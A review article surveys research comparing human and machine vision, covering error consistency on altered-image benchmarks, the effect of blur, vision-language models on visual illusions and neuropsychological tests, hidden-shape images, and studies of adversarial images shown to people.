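*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) introduced model-vs-human, the test on which most later work builds. It has 17 sets of altered images in 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair and aeroplane. Twelve sets each use one kind of alteration, such as noise, blur, low contrast, rotation or false colour, mostly at several strengths. The other five contain sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and photographs restyled as paintings.

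Ninety volunteers gave 85,120 answers in standard 200 ms trials. Several volunteers saw the same pictures, so their mistakes can be compared picture by picture. The final scores exclude the mildest alterations and those so severe that people were right less than 20% of the time.

People identified about 72% of the altered images correctly, and an ordinary ResNet-50 identified 55.9%. The best of the 52 networks in the study had caught up with people or passed them. CLIP scored 70.8%, a vision transformer trained on 14 million images scored 73.3%, and Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained on 300 million images, scored 82.9%.

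The size of the training set made the biggest difference. Learning without labels made almost no difference when the networks compared had trained on images altered in the same ways. Geirhos and colleagues had mixed feelings about this, because cognitive science and neuroscience had offered many ideas for making networks see more like people, yet adding data did more than any other change they tested.

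### Measuring shared mistakes

Suppose a person is right on 72% of a set of images and a model on 78%. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on 0.72 × 0.78 = 56.16% of the images and both wrong on 0.28 × 0.22 = 6.16%. They would therefore agree, meaning both be right or both be wrong, on about 62.3% of the images by chance alone.

Error consistency corrects for this chance agreement. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted it from Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to measure how well two raters agree:

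κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If the person and the model actually agree on 75% of the images, κ is (0.75 − 0.623) ÷ (1 − 0.623), or about 0.34, which is about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A κ of 1 means that two observers fail on exactly the same images, and a κ of 0 means that their mistakes overlap no more than expected by chance.

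Two observers can have high error consistency and still use different methods, just as two sorting programs can produce the same list by different steps. A score near zero is more informative, because observers who use the same method should find the same images hard. In the 2020 study, 16 networks trained on ImageNet agreed with one another even more than people did, but on line drawings and cue-conflict images, error consistency between networks and people was close to zero.

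On the larger 2021 benchmark, the average error consistency between two people was 0.43. Among the networks, CLIP had the highest error consistency with people, at 0.28. ResNet-50 scored 0.21, and Noisy Student, the most accurate network, only 0.17. Adversarial training raised error consistency but lowered accuracy on the altered images. The ResNet-50 with the strongest adversarial training had an error consistency of 0.24 and an accuracy of 50.1%, compared with 0.18 and 54.5% for its ordinarily trained counterpart.

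The averages hide differences between the image sets. On sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images, people were still more robust than the networks, and more accurate networks made more human-like mistakes. On the other 12 sets, where the best networks had overtaken people, the mistakes of more accurate networks were no more human-like than those of less accurate ones.

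Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks resemble one another because they learn the same shortcuts from similar photographs. Shortcuts are features that happen to go with a label in the training set. On edge drawings, ResNet-50 had an error consistency of 0.68 with VGG-16, a network of a different design trained on the same photographs. Its error consistency with a second ResNet-50, trained on stylised images, was only 0.10. On silhouettes, the two values were nearly equal (0.71 and 0.67), so shared training data can be only part of the explanation.

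### Imagen and the effect of blur

In 2023 a different kind of model, Google's text-to-image generator Imagen, did better. To use it as a classifier, researchers add noise to a picture, have the model remove the noise once for each candidate label, and choose the label that gives the most accurate result. Jaini and colleagues reported that Imagen had an error consistency of 0.31 with people and a shape bias of 0.99. They suggested that the cause might be its generative training or the noise used in that training.

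Vision scientists have long disagreed about whether the brain recognises objects only by working forwards from the image or also relies on an internal model of how objects produce images. A generative model that made human-like mistakes would be some evidence for the internal model.

Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, found a more mundane explanation. Imagen shrinks each benchmark picture from 224 by 224 pixels to 64 by 64. Shrinking removes high spatial frequencies, which carry fine lines and textures, and keeps low ones, which carry broad patches of light and dark. Blurring has much the same effect, so both are low-pass filters.

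Wolff and colleagues tested whether a filter alone could make a model's mistakes more human-like. They shrank or blurred the test images before giving them to a large CLIP model, which is not generative, without retraining it.

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |
| ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer | 0.26 | 0.87 | 80% |
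| CLIP, no filter | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |
| CLIP, images shrunk to 64 by 64 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 75% |
| CLIP, images blurred | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |
| CLIP, filter fitted to people's answers | 0.38 | 0.95 | 73% |

Blurring closed 60% of the gap between CLIP and people. Most of the other models Wolff and colleagues tested also improved with some blur. The last row probably makes the fitted filter look slightly better than it is, because the researchers fitted and scored it on the same images.

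The experiment changed only CLIP's input, so it does not rule out some benefit from generative training. But shrinking the images raised CLIP's score by 0.07, more than twice Imagen's lead over unfiltered CLIP, which leaves little of that lead for generative training to explain.

Blurring also lowered CLIP's accuracy by 6 points, so the more human-like model was less robust. CLIP's shape bias rose from 0.60 to 0.96 at the same time, which is further evidence that a stronger shape bias alone does not make a network more robust.

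### What the eye passes on in 200 milliseconds

Blur probably makes CLIP's mistakes more human-like because the human visual system filters images too. Vision scientists measure contrast sensitivity by showing people striped patterns and finding the faintest contrast at which they can still see the stripes. People are most sensitive to stripes of medium width when they have plenty of time, but their sensitivity shifts towards wider stripes when the pattern appears only briefly. Wolff and colleagues calculate that, at a viewing time of 200 ms, the sensitivity curve is close to that of a simple blur. Without the blur, a network receives fine detail at full strength and can use detail that the volunteers could hardly see.

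The blur that best fits the human contrast sensitivity curve has a width of about 2.5 pixels, the same as the blur that gave CLIP its highest error consistency. The match might be a coincidence, since Wolff and colleagues had picked CLIP's blur for its score. But they also filtered the images with the curve itself, using a formula published in 1979. This gave an error consistency of 0.365, statistically indistinguishable from the best blur's score. That result is stronger evidence because nobody had tuned the curve to the benchmark. Training on blurred images, a different procedure, has raised error consistency much less.

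The explanation applies only to brief viewing. With more time, people see finer detail and move their eyes, so a different filter might suit them better. Wolff and colleagues did not test this, partly because people given more time would make too few mistakes to compare.

### How early the differences arise

If the filtering in the eye and the first stages of vision matters, people and networks should differ even when people have very little viewing time. A rival hypothesis is that networks are good models of the first forward sweep through the ventral stream, and that feedback then causes people's mistakes to diverge. If so, cutting the viewing time should make people's mistakes more like those of networks.

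*Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* (Klein, Brendel and Wichmann, 2026) tested this prediction. Volunteers saw pictures from eight categories for 8.3 to 267 ms, each followed by a mask, and had 800 ms to tap an answer on a touchscreen. Each volunteer completed 5,760 trials. Some pictures were clear and others were noisy or blurred. The researchers gave the same pictures to ten networks.

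After seeing an image for 17 ms, people were right 40% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. At 8.3 ms, when they could barely see the noisy and blurred pictures, their error consistency with the networks was about zero. It rose with viewing time but never exceeded 0.4, roughly the level found in earlier experiments, so shorter viewing did not make people's mistakes more like those of the networks.

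This counts against late feedback as the main cause of the difference, though it does not rule out feedback. The median answer came 694 ms after the picture appeared. Tapping a highlighted button alone took 367 ms, and signals need about 100 ms to reach the inferior temporal cortex. That leaves about 200 ms in which feedback could have influenced the answer.

Klein and colleagues were fairly confident that no other network trained purely for performance would reliably make more human-like mistakes. The blurred CLIP model does so, but only because Wolff and colleagues changed its input. The two findings are consistent, because a mismatch in the input would be present from the start.

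Their study also exposed a weakness of error consistency. When observers make very few mistakes, a single image can change the score a great deal. Suppose two observers are both right on 96 images, both wrong on one, and disagree on two, with one mistake each. Their κ is 0.49. If both also fail on one more image, it rises to 0.66. Error consistency is therefore of little use on clear photographs, and the images have to be degraded enough to cause mistakes.

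Another possible flaw is that model-vs-human takes its pictures from ImageNet's training set, which many of the networks were trained on. This matters a great deal for clear pictures, where one pair of networks had an error consistency of 0.67 on new photographs and 0.0 on training photographs. For noisy and blurred pictures, however, the scores on new and training photographs were almost perfectly correlated, so the benchmark's results for strongly degraded images should hold.

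### Why a very accurate model cannot match human mistakes

A model far more accurate than people makes too few mistakes to match theirs. Suppose a person is right on 72% of images and a model is right on 95%. They agree most often if the person also misclassifies every image the model gets wrong. Both are then right on 72% of the images and both wrong on 5%, so they agree on 77%. Chance alone would produce 69.8% agreement, so κ can be at most (0.77 − 0.698) ÷ (1 − 0.698), or about 0.24. A model that is always right agrees with the person on 72% of the images, exactly what chance predicts, so its κ is zero.

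Wolff and colleagues calculated this limit for the whole benchmark. The highest possible error consistency with people is 0.674, for a model that is right on 67% of the images. Above that accuracy, the limit falls, reaching zero at 100%.

The agreement of 0.43 between people is a useful yardstick, but the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given how much people differ, is well above it. A model that was right on the images most volunteers recognised and wrong on those most of them missed would agree with each volunteer better than volunteers agree with one another, because it would not have their individual lapses.

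The limit matters much less when accuracies are close. On a single set of images, a model that is right on 78% and a person who is right on 72% could have a κ as high as 0.84. CLIP's κ of 0.28 is so far below this that the gap is probably due more to CLIP making different mistakes from people than to it making fewer.

A psychologist who wants a model of human vision would have good reason to give up accuracy to make a network's mistakes more human-like, but an engineer would have little reason to. Wolff and colleagues think the conflict between accuracy and human-like mistakes does not come only from the formula, because a machine that outperforms people must be using features that people do not use.

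### Corruptions that the web does not contain

Many of the networks that overtook people had learned from pictures on the web, where blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures are common. Their high scores might mean only that they had met those corruptions before. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, therefore designed six corruptions that are unlikely to occur there:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of a picture with a small photograph of similar colour.
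- Glitch shifts parts of the picture and its colour channels sideways.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture in short strokes.
- Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.
- Geometric shapes covers the picture with circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers covers it with pieces of other photographs.

Nineteen people sorted the corrupted pictures into 16 categories. They had 2.5 seconds per picture, more than ten times as long as in model-vs-human, so hurried viewing is unlikely to explain their scores. The table gives accuracy averaged over five strengths of each corruption. The "best model" is the one with the highest accuracy among the 18 whose results Li and colleagues list.

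| Corruption | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitch | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

The best people and the best models were close on the first three corruptions, though people beat every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines. The best model was far ahead on the other three. Networks have improved, since an older ResNet-50 averaged 19.9% over all six corruptions and the best single model averaged 67.5%.

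Background cues and training may explain part of the models' lead. At the highest strength, stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models then rely on the visible background, as a person might guess "boat" from a strip of water. A model that does this is robust to stickers but could fail when an object appears somewhere unusual. Some of the models were also trained to fill in hidden parts of images, so partly covered objects were not entirely new to them.

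The models' error consistency with people was roughly 0.4 or less, no higher than in earlier work. Li and colleagues could not compare this with the consistency between people, because only one person saw each picture. Still, the best models had become more robust than people on several unfamiliar corruptions, while their mistakes had not become clearly more human-like.

### Mild and severe degradation

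An average over all strengths of degradation can hide how the comparison changes as images get harder. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, regraded the model-vs-human images by how difficult people found them. For each alteration and strength, they converted people's accuracy p into a logit, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and calculated:

score = (mean logit on altered images − mean logit on unaltered images) ÷ standard deviation on unaltered images.

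Suppose people are right on 95% of unaltered images, a logit of 2.94, with a standard deviation of 0.5. An alteration that reduces their accuracy to 73%, a logit of 0.99, scores (0.99 − 2.94) ÷ 0.5, or −3.9. Researchers can use this scale to compare a given amount of blur with a given loss of contrast, although the two are measured in different units.

The scores fell into four groups. In the first, people did about as well as on unaltered images. The second and third covered mild and severe degradation. In the fourth, people were guessing, so their mistakes had no pattern for a model to match. Xu and colleagues left that group out when they ranked the models.

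One study combined error consistency with a measure of how often two observers choose the same wrong label when both are wrong. Networks trained on images and text together, such as CLIP, were the most consistently human-like. Under mild degradation, convolutional networks made more human-like mistakes than vision transformers trained on images alone. Under severe degradation the order reversed, and the error consistency of convolutional networks fell almost to zero for strong blur and noise. No model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other.

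Xu and colleagues suggest that mild degradation leaves texture and shape partly intact, so a network that relies on texture can still give the same answers as a person who relies on shape. Severe degradation removes the texture and exposes the difference. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the families of networks also differ in their training data. Still, the reversal shows that a network that makes human-like mistakes on mildly degraded images may not do so on severely degraded ones.

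### One-way confusions

Mistakes can also run mainly in one direction. An observer might often call a cat a dog but rarely call a dog a cat. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) looked for such imbalances in people's and networks' answers to 12 kinds of altered images, across the 120 possible pairs of the 16 categories.

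People's confusions were lopsided in more of the pairs than networks' were (71% versus 54%), but by less on average (about 4 percentage points versus about 14). When networks were wrong, they tended to give the same few answers, and those answers changed with the kind of alteration.

The number of lopsided pairs is a less reliable measure than the size of the imbalance, because it counts any difference, however tiny, and so depends on how many answers the experimenters collected. When Caglar and colleagues pooled answers over the different strengths of each alteration, the human figure rose to 92%. The imbalance averaged between 2.4 and 4.3 points for individual volunteers, and between 12.1 and 15.4 for the ordinary convolutional networks.

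The networks with the most human-like error consistency, including CLIP, did not share the human pattern either. In the pooled analysis, their confusions were lopsided in about half of the pairs. Two observers can therefore fail on many of the same images but give different wrong answers.

It is uncertain whether the human pattern helps with robustness. In simulations that held accuracy equal, Caglar and colleagues found that observers with many weak imbalances preserved more information about the true category than observers with a few strong ones. In the real data, however, differences in accuracy explained most of the relationship.

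Networks trained on degraded images also did well without showing the human pattern. Some were trained on one kind of degradation and others on a mixture of noises, and both groups were more accurate than people on the test images. Their confusions were as weakly lopsided as people's, by 3 points or less, but only 50% to 58% of the pairs were lopsided at all.

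## Vision-language models on illusions and clinical tests of vision

A classifier picks one label from a fixed list, so its mistakes on blurred pictures or silhouettes are mistakes of recognition. A vision-language model answers questions about a picture in words. People use these models to read charts, check photographs and describe scenes, and a test that only asks for one of 16 categories would cover little of that. But a vision-language model's wrong answers are harder to interpret than a classifier's. The model may have missed the relevant detail, detected it but reasoned badly, or mishandled the form of the question. If the picture is famous, the model may also have repeated what its training text said about it.

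### Control questions

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines are equal in length, but the one with fins that open outwards looks longer than the one that ends in arrowheads. If a model answers that this line is longer, a psychologist changes one thing at a time to find out why.

Vision scientists call the elements that cause an illusion, such as the fins in the Müller-Lyer illusion, its inducers. To test whether a model can see a difference in length without the fins, a psychologist removes them and makes one line 10% longer. A model that cannot pick the longer line has a problem unrelated to illusions.

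A psychologist can test how a model handles the wording of a question by asking whether two lines are the same length and, separately, whether they are different lengths. One answer should be yes and the other no. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) put such pairs of questions to 15 models from 2025. The smallest, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, gave the same answer to both questions in 46.82% of pairs, so its scores are weak evidence about its vision. GPT-5 gave opposite answers in 92.32% of pairs, but in about a third of those both answers were wrong, which confusion over the wording cannot explain.

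Psychologists can test a model's reasoning by keeping the picture the same and changing how much help the model gets. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini on eye charts on which the letter E points in different directions. The models read the charts with and without a written rule for working out the direction, and with short and extended reasoning. If such help raises a model's score, the model had picked up enough detail from the picture but had trouble reasoning about it.

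The wording of a question must not give away the answer. *Seeing is Believing* (2026), a test built on pictures that contradict common sense, rules out phrases such as "what is unusual about" and includes wrong answers that common sense would suggest.

### Famous illusions with the answer changed

The Ebbinghaus illusion consists of two equal discs, one surrounded by large circles and the other by small ones. The disc among the small circles looks bigger. A model that answers "the same size" could have learned that answer from a psychology textbook, so a correct answer doesn't show that it compared the discs in the image.

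Sun and colleagues altered 27 classic illusions, at ten strengths, so that the correct answer changed, for instance by making one disc larger. They also made versions of every picture without the inducers, the elements that cause the illusion. A model scored a point for a picture only if it answered both the "same" question and the "different" question correctly.

| Model | Original illusions | Altered illusions | Average | Average without inducers |
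|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 4% | 48% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76% | 21% | 48% | 71% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 71% | 23% | 47% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68% | 28% | 48% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 51% | 48% | 73% |

The other models were GPT-5-Mini and Nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and six from the Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL families. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models fail for different reasons, based on how far accuracy fell after the alteration with and without the inducers. GPT-5's accuracy fell 87.27 points with the inducers and 44.31 without them, a ratio of 1.97, which they interpret as memory overriding vision. For Claude Opus 4.1 the ratio was 1.01, which they interpret as competition between memory and vision. They say Claude Haiku 4.5 relies on the picture.

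The averages suggest a simpler explanation. The alteration reverses the correct answer, so a model that ignores it gets one version right and the other wrong, averaging 50%. All five models in the table averaged slightly less. So with the inducers present, their answers hardly depended on whether the discs really differed, and the models varied mainly in how often they answered "the same". Psychologists call such a preference a response bias and measure it separately from sensitivity, the ability to tell two cases apart. Without the inducers, all five models showed some sensitivity.

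The effect of instructions supports the same conclusion. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully, its accuracy on altered size illusions rose by 64 points and its accuracy on the originals fell by 84. Merely switching its answer from "the same" to "different" would produce both changes, though Sun and colleagues took the rise as a sign of visual ability that memory had suppressed.

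As a human baseline, Sun and colleagues measured the threshold strength at which people noticed an alteration about 95% of the time. Some of the alterations were weaker than that, so a perfect score shouldn't be expected, but GPT-5 stayed between 0% and 5% at every strength. Without the inducers, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 70% to 25% as the alteration became stronger. This remains puzzling, because a bigger difference should be easier to see.

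### How an illusion looks and what is there

In October 2026 Eiji Watanabe, a neurophysiologist in Japan, tested two much newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. For *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026), Watanabe drew 300 new pictures of 25 illusions and collected 460,800 one-word answers. Each illusion had a normal version, a version with the inducers reversed, and a control without them. Each model ran both with and without extended reasoning ("thinking").

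The wording of the question strongly affected the answers. Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time when asked which line is actually longer, but both models often gave it when asked which line looks longer, even after being told that the lines were equal. Similarly, people still see one Müller-Lyer line as longer after measuring both.

To rule out a habit of answering "top", Watanabe calculated how often the answers that named a side matched the side people would choose. Reversing the inducers moves the illusion to the other side, so a fixed habit scores 0.5. After reading the truth, Sonnet with thinking scored 0.85 on average and 1.00 on the Müller-Lyer figure. Haiku without thinking scored 0.55, so its answers had little or no relation to the inducers.

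For some figures, the models responded to the general look of the picture. The Kanizsa figure shows three discs with wedges cut out, and people see a triangle whose corners fill the wedges. When Watanabe turned the wedges outwards, which removes the triangle, the models still reported a triangle 90% to 100% of the time. They also reported movement in two motion illusions that had been altered to look still to people. *The Illusion-Illusion* (2024) had described the same kind of error in earlier models.

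These results do not show that the newer models have overcome GPT-5's failure. Watanabe included real 10% differences only in pictures without inducers, where Sonnet detected them at least 99% of the time. In the illusions, the compared parts were always equal, so a model could answer the factual question perfectly by recognising the figure and recalling the textbook answer. Neither newer model has yet been tested on the crucial case, a real difference among misleading inducers. Watanabe also took the expected human answers from earlier research rather than testing people.

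### Clinical tests

Neurologists and psychologists use standard tests to assess patients' vision after a stroke or injury. The tests separately measure low-level abilities, such as comparing the lengths of two lines, mid-level abilities, such as grouping fragments into a figure, and high-level abilities, such as naming an object. A patient can lose one of these abilities and keep the others.

In *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025), researchers at the University of Auckland gave 51 tests, 29 of them clinical and the rest from experimental psychology, to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro between August and November 2024. The researchers took the human baseline from published norms for 24 tests and from an online experiment with 60 volunteers for the rest. Clinicians treat a score more than two standard deviations below the healthy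 average as an impairment. By that standard, GPT-4o and Claude were impaired on 18 of the 50 tests for which the researchers had the necessary figures, and Gemini on 16.

The models were slightly better than people at high-level recognition and much worse at low- and mid-level tasks. In one clinical item, the test-taker has to name three letters drawn on top of one another. The models matched people when the letters stood apart, but their accuracy dropped considerably when the letters overlapped. The letters and the form of the answer were the same in both cases, so the overlap itself must have caused the drop.

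The general contrast between high-level and simpler tasks is less clear. In most high-level tests the model had to give a name, while in many of the others it had to compare two or three separate images, so the form of the task may explain part of the gap. The clinical cut-off can also exaggerate a deficit. If healthy adults average 98% with a standard deviation of one point, a model that scores 95% counts as impaired. Some tests also had only five trials.

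Other evidence suggests that part of the problem lies in vision. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could match identical shapes shown with different rotations, colours or surroundings. Models did far worse than people on abstract shapes with no name, and so did DINO, an image network that uses no language. But the language stage can evidently fail too. The Auckland researchers cite work on open models in which the image network had captured relations such as relative length and the language model failed to use them.

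These scores are old, and there seems to be no published rerun of the full Auckland battery on models from 2026. Researchers have since tested particular abilities. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) examined how 30 vision models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, group elements, and found that greater accuracy did not make models group more like people. *KidVis* (2026) reports average scores across six visual abilities of 95.32 out of 100 for children and 40.05 for GPT-4o, but it tested only three children, aged six to seven, and GPT-4o dates from 2024.

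### Shapes hidden in scenes

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Hemmat, Davies and colleagues, 2024) introduced IllusionBench, a benchmark of some 32,500 images in which parts of a scene form a hidden shape. For example, the waves and rocks of an ocean may form the outline of a turtle. An image generator made each image by fitting one of 11 kinds of scene to a black-and-white shape, which could be an everyday object, a company logo or an icon. The vision-language model being tested had to choose the hidden shape from a list, and the correct answer for the turtle is "animal".

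Sixty people identified between 95.6% and 97.2% of the shapes in samples from the three sets, while most of the 14 models identified 10% to 30%. The 14 were GPT-4o, Gemini Flash, four versions of LLaVA, two of InstructBLIP, CogVLM, BLIP-2, Qwen-VL-Chat and three models that combine several specialised networks. They were usually better at naming the scene than the shape. Hemmat and colleagues warn against comparing the human and model scores directly, because the people had been trained with worked examples. But worked examples in the prompt did not help the five open models that received them, so the missing training probably explains little of the gap.

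Hemmat and colleagues' *Hidden in Plain Sight* used only shapes that the model had already named correctly in plain black and white, so it could already recognise and name them. The study also tested CLIP, which does not answer in words. A simple readout trained on CLIP's output identified the shape in new kinds of scene 22.36% of the time. Retraining the whole network on hidden shapes raised accuracy to 73.00%. The original network had therefore lost most of the information about the shape, or at least encoded it in a form the simple readout could not use, before any reasoning in words could begin.

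A much simpler remedy works for similar pictures. *SemVink* (2025) tested models on hidden words and objects that they missed at full size. Shrinking the images to between 32 and 128 pixels raised accuracy to between 91.07% and 100%. Shrinking acts as a low-pass filter, as it did in the experiments of Wolff and colleagues. Telling the models to zoom out made no difference, because an instruction does not change the pixels they receive.

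The problem persisted in late 2026. In October, *When MLLMs miss what humans read* (2026) described text that people can read by squinting but models miss, and reported a model trained to read it without first shrinking the image. The IllusionBench scores come from 2024 models and are weak evidence of how current ones perform.

### An illusion that moves an object

All the tests so far use a single still picture. After watching something drift to the right for a while, a person sees a stationary object slightly to the left of where it is, which is a form of the motion aftereffect. In *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks* (*Current Biology*, 2026), Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues tested whether the monkey brain and neural networks show the same shift. Neuroscience News covered the study in October in *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026).

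Twenty-two people watched drifting stripes for 30 seconds, then again for three seconds between trials. In each trial, they saw an object for 100 ms and clicked where its centre had been. Their clicks shifted 0.20 degrees to the left after rightward motion, roughly a tenth of a thumb's width at arm's length, and 0.13 degrees to the right after leftward motion.

The researchers recorded from neurons in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex. They trained a program to estimate an object's position from activity recorded before any motion, then applied it unchanged to activity recorded after it. The table gives the difference between the positions after leftward and rightward motion. Positive values are in the direction people report.

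| Observer | Shift in position |
|---|---|
| People | 0.33° |
| Monkey inferior temporal cortex | 0.84° |
| SlowFast, a video network | 0.019° |
| ResNet-18 with fading responses | 0.0018° |
| ConvRNN, a network with feedback | −0.0016° |

The monkeys' shift was significant only after rightward motion (0.71 degrees). The 0.14-degree shift after leftward motion could have been chance.

An ordinary image network does not retain information about earlier pictures, so it cannot show an aftereffect. For a fairer test, Yakubovskaya and colleagues made the responses of five such networks (AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18, SimCLR and a vision transformer) fade over time at rates measured in the monkeys. None showed a shift of more than 0.002 degrees. The two networks designed for video also shifted little, although SlowFast shifted in the same direction as humans, by about a seventeenth as much. An earlier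 conference abstract from the same university, *Motion adaptation induced object position bias in macaque IT*, reported a bias in SlowFast in its full title.

When the researchers applied the changes measured in the monkeys' neurons to the networks' internal responses, the networks' estimates did shift. This shows that a network's internal code can accommodate the illusion, but not how a network could come to produce it. The networks date from about 2012 to 2020, although Neuroscience News describes them as state of the art. The study included no vision-language models, so it leaves open whether a current model that processes video would show the shift.

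### What a shared illusion would show

A model that gives the human answer to an illusion may have made the same assumption as the visual system, or it may have learned how people describe the picture. Watanabe's data cannot separate these explanations, but a network trained without text can help. Discover Magazine's *Optical Illusions Can Trick Artificial Intelligence, Just Like They Fool Us* describes PredNet, a network that Watanabe and colleagues trained only to predict the next frame of a video. PredNet predicted motion in the "rotating snakes", a still pattern of rings that seems to turn, but not in a similar pattern that looks still to people.

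This supports the theory that the illusion is a side effect of prediction, which usually helps a viewer keep up with a moving world. But PredNet matches human vision only partly. People stop seeing the rotation when they fix their eyes on one spot, and the neuroscientist Susana Martínez-Conde told Discover that the illusion depends on eye movements, which PredNet does not make. Discover also cites a 2026 study in which everyone in a group with an average age of about 23 saw the snakes move, but only 16% of a group with an average age of 74 did.

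Sharing an illusion is therefore neither a fault nor a merit in itself. If a network shared Adelson's checkerboard illusion because it compared each square with its neighbours, it should also judge surfaces more reliably when the lighting changes. Checking this would directly test whether the human assumption makes a network more robust, but none of these illusion studies did so.

The right answer also depends on what the user needs to know. A designer may want to know how a poster will look to people, while a factory inspector needs to know whether two parts are the same length. Sonnet 5.5 answered those two kinds of question differently, which suits a general-purpose model better than always describing what people would see or always describing what is physically there.

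### From test scores to use

Hidden shapes have the clearest link to practical robustness. *Hidden in Plain Sight* points out that someone could get hateful images past an automatic filter by hiding them in harmless scenes, where people can still make them out. Chen and Soydaner (2026), in *Now You See the Hate*, work on detecting such images by examining several views of each one. Shrinking images worked in *SemVink*, which suggests that even one extra, much smaller copy of each image could help a filter, though it would not protect the filter against small adversarial changes.

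The clinical scores are harder to apply to practical uses. The models that failed to compare lines could still name objects well, so a low score on a simple task does not predict failure on a harder one. A low score is more likely to matter when the job includes the same task, such as reading overlapping labels. The Auckland researchers note that a model could solve many of the comparisons by writing code to measure the image. Watanabe's models had no tools, so a product that can crop, shrink or measure a picture may do better.

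## Adversarial images shown to people

The illusion studies tested models on pictures that fool people. Researchers can also show people pictures made to fool networks. If people were completely immune to these images, the brain would prove that a defence exists. If the images sway people in the same direction as networks, even slightly, they exploit features that human vision also responds to. Four studies published between 2018 and 2023 reached different conclusions, largely because they questioned people in different ways.

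### Attacking a brain without its gradient

Attackers usually use a network's gradient to make adversarial images, but nobody can compute a gradient for a brain. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) relied instead on transfer, the tendency of an image that fools one network to fool others. Because an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another, they attacked ten convolutional networks at once and hoped the resulting images would also fool people.

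They passed each picture through an artificial retina, a filter that blurs it increasingly towards the edges, before it reached the network. Without this filter, the attack could have relied on fine detail at the edges, which a person looking at the centre cannot see.

The 38 volunteers saw each picture for 63 or 71 ms, followed by a rapid series of masks, and then chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. With unlimited time, people hardly ever mistake a cat for a dog, so a slight bias towards "dog" would not show up in their answers. At 63 ms they make some mistakes even on clean pictures, and a slight bias can change how many they make. The short display and the masks also limit feedback in the visual system, which ordinary networks lack.

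The perturbations (the changes added to the pictures) could be up to 32/255, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet, and people could see them on the screen. Noise that strong might cause mistakes just by degrading the picture, so Elsayed and colleagues also tested the same perturbations flipped upside down, which kept the amount of noise the same but broke its alignment with the picture. Two networks that had played no part in the attack were fooled by the upright perturbations on 57% to 89% of images and by the flipped ones on at most 1.5%.

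In another control, neither of the available answers was correct. A volunteer might see an image of an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog", so poor picture quality cannot explain a preference for "dog".

The volunteers chose the attacker's category more often than chance in all three tasks (cat or dog, spider or snake, and broccoli or cabbage). When the right answer was available, they also made more mistakes with upright perturbations than with flipped ones. Most volunteers did more than one task, and accuracy was lower with the upright perturbations in 61 of the 91 combinations of volunteer and task.

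The effect mostly disappeared when people had time to look. In one example from Elsayed and colleagues, four of six volunteers called a perturbed image of a spider a snake after a brief glimpse, but none of the 13 people who later looked at it for longer did. Feedback in the brain may make people robust. People with more time may instead still be vulnerable, but to attacks that cannot be designed using purely feedforward networks. Or a longer look may simply provide more evidence of the spider. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

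### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) used images that other researchers had made purely to fool machines. They told online participants that a machine had labelled each image and asked them to guess the label, with no time limit. Their eight experiments involved 1,800 people and five sets of images.

Four of the experiments used "fooling images", which look like abstract patterns but which a network confidently labels as, say, a bagel or a pinwheel. The other four used coloured static, altered handwritten digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and 3D objects with a misleading surface.

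Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the share of people who agreed with the machine more often than chance, which was 98% in the first experiment and at least 81% in all the others. They concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly reliable guide to how machines classify images, including those the machines get wrong.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the same data to calculate how often people agreed with the machine.

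| Images and choice of answers | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
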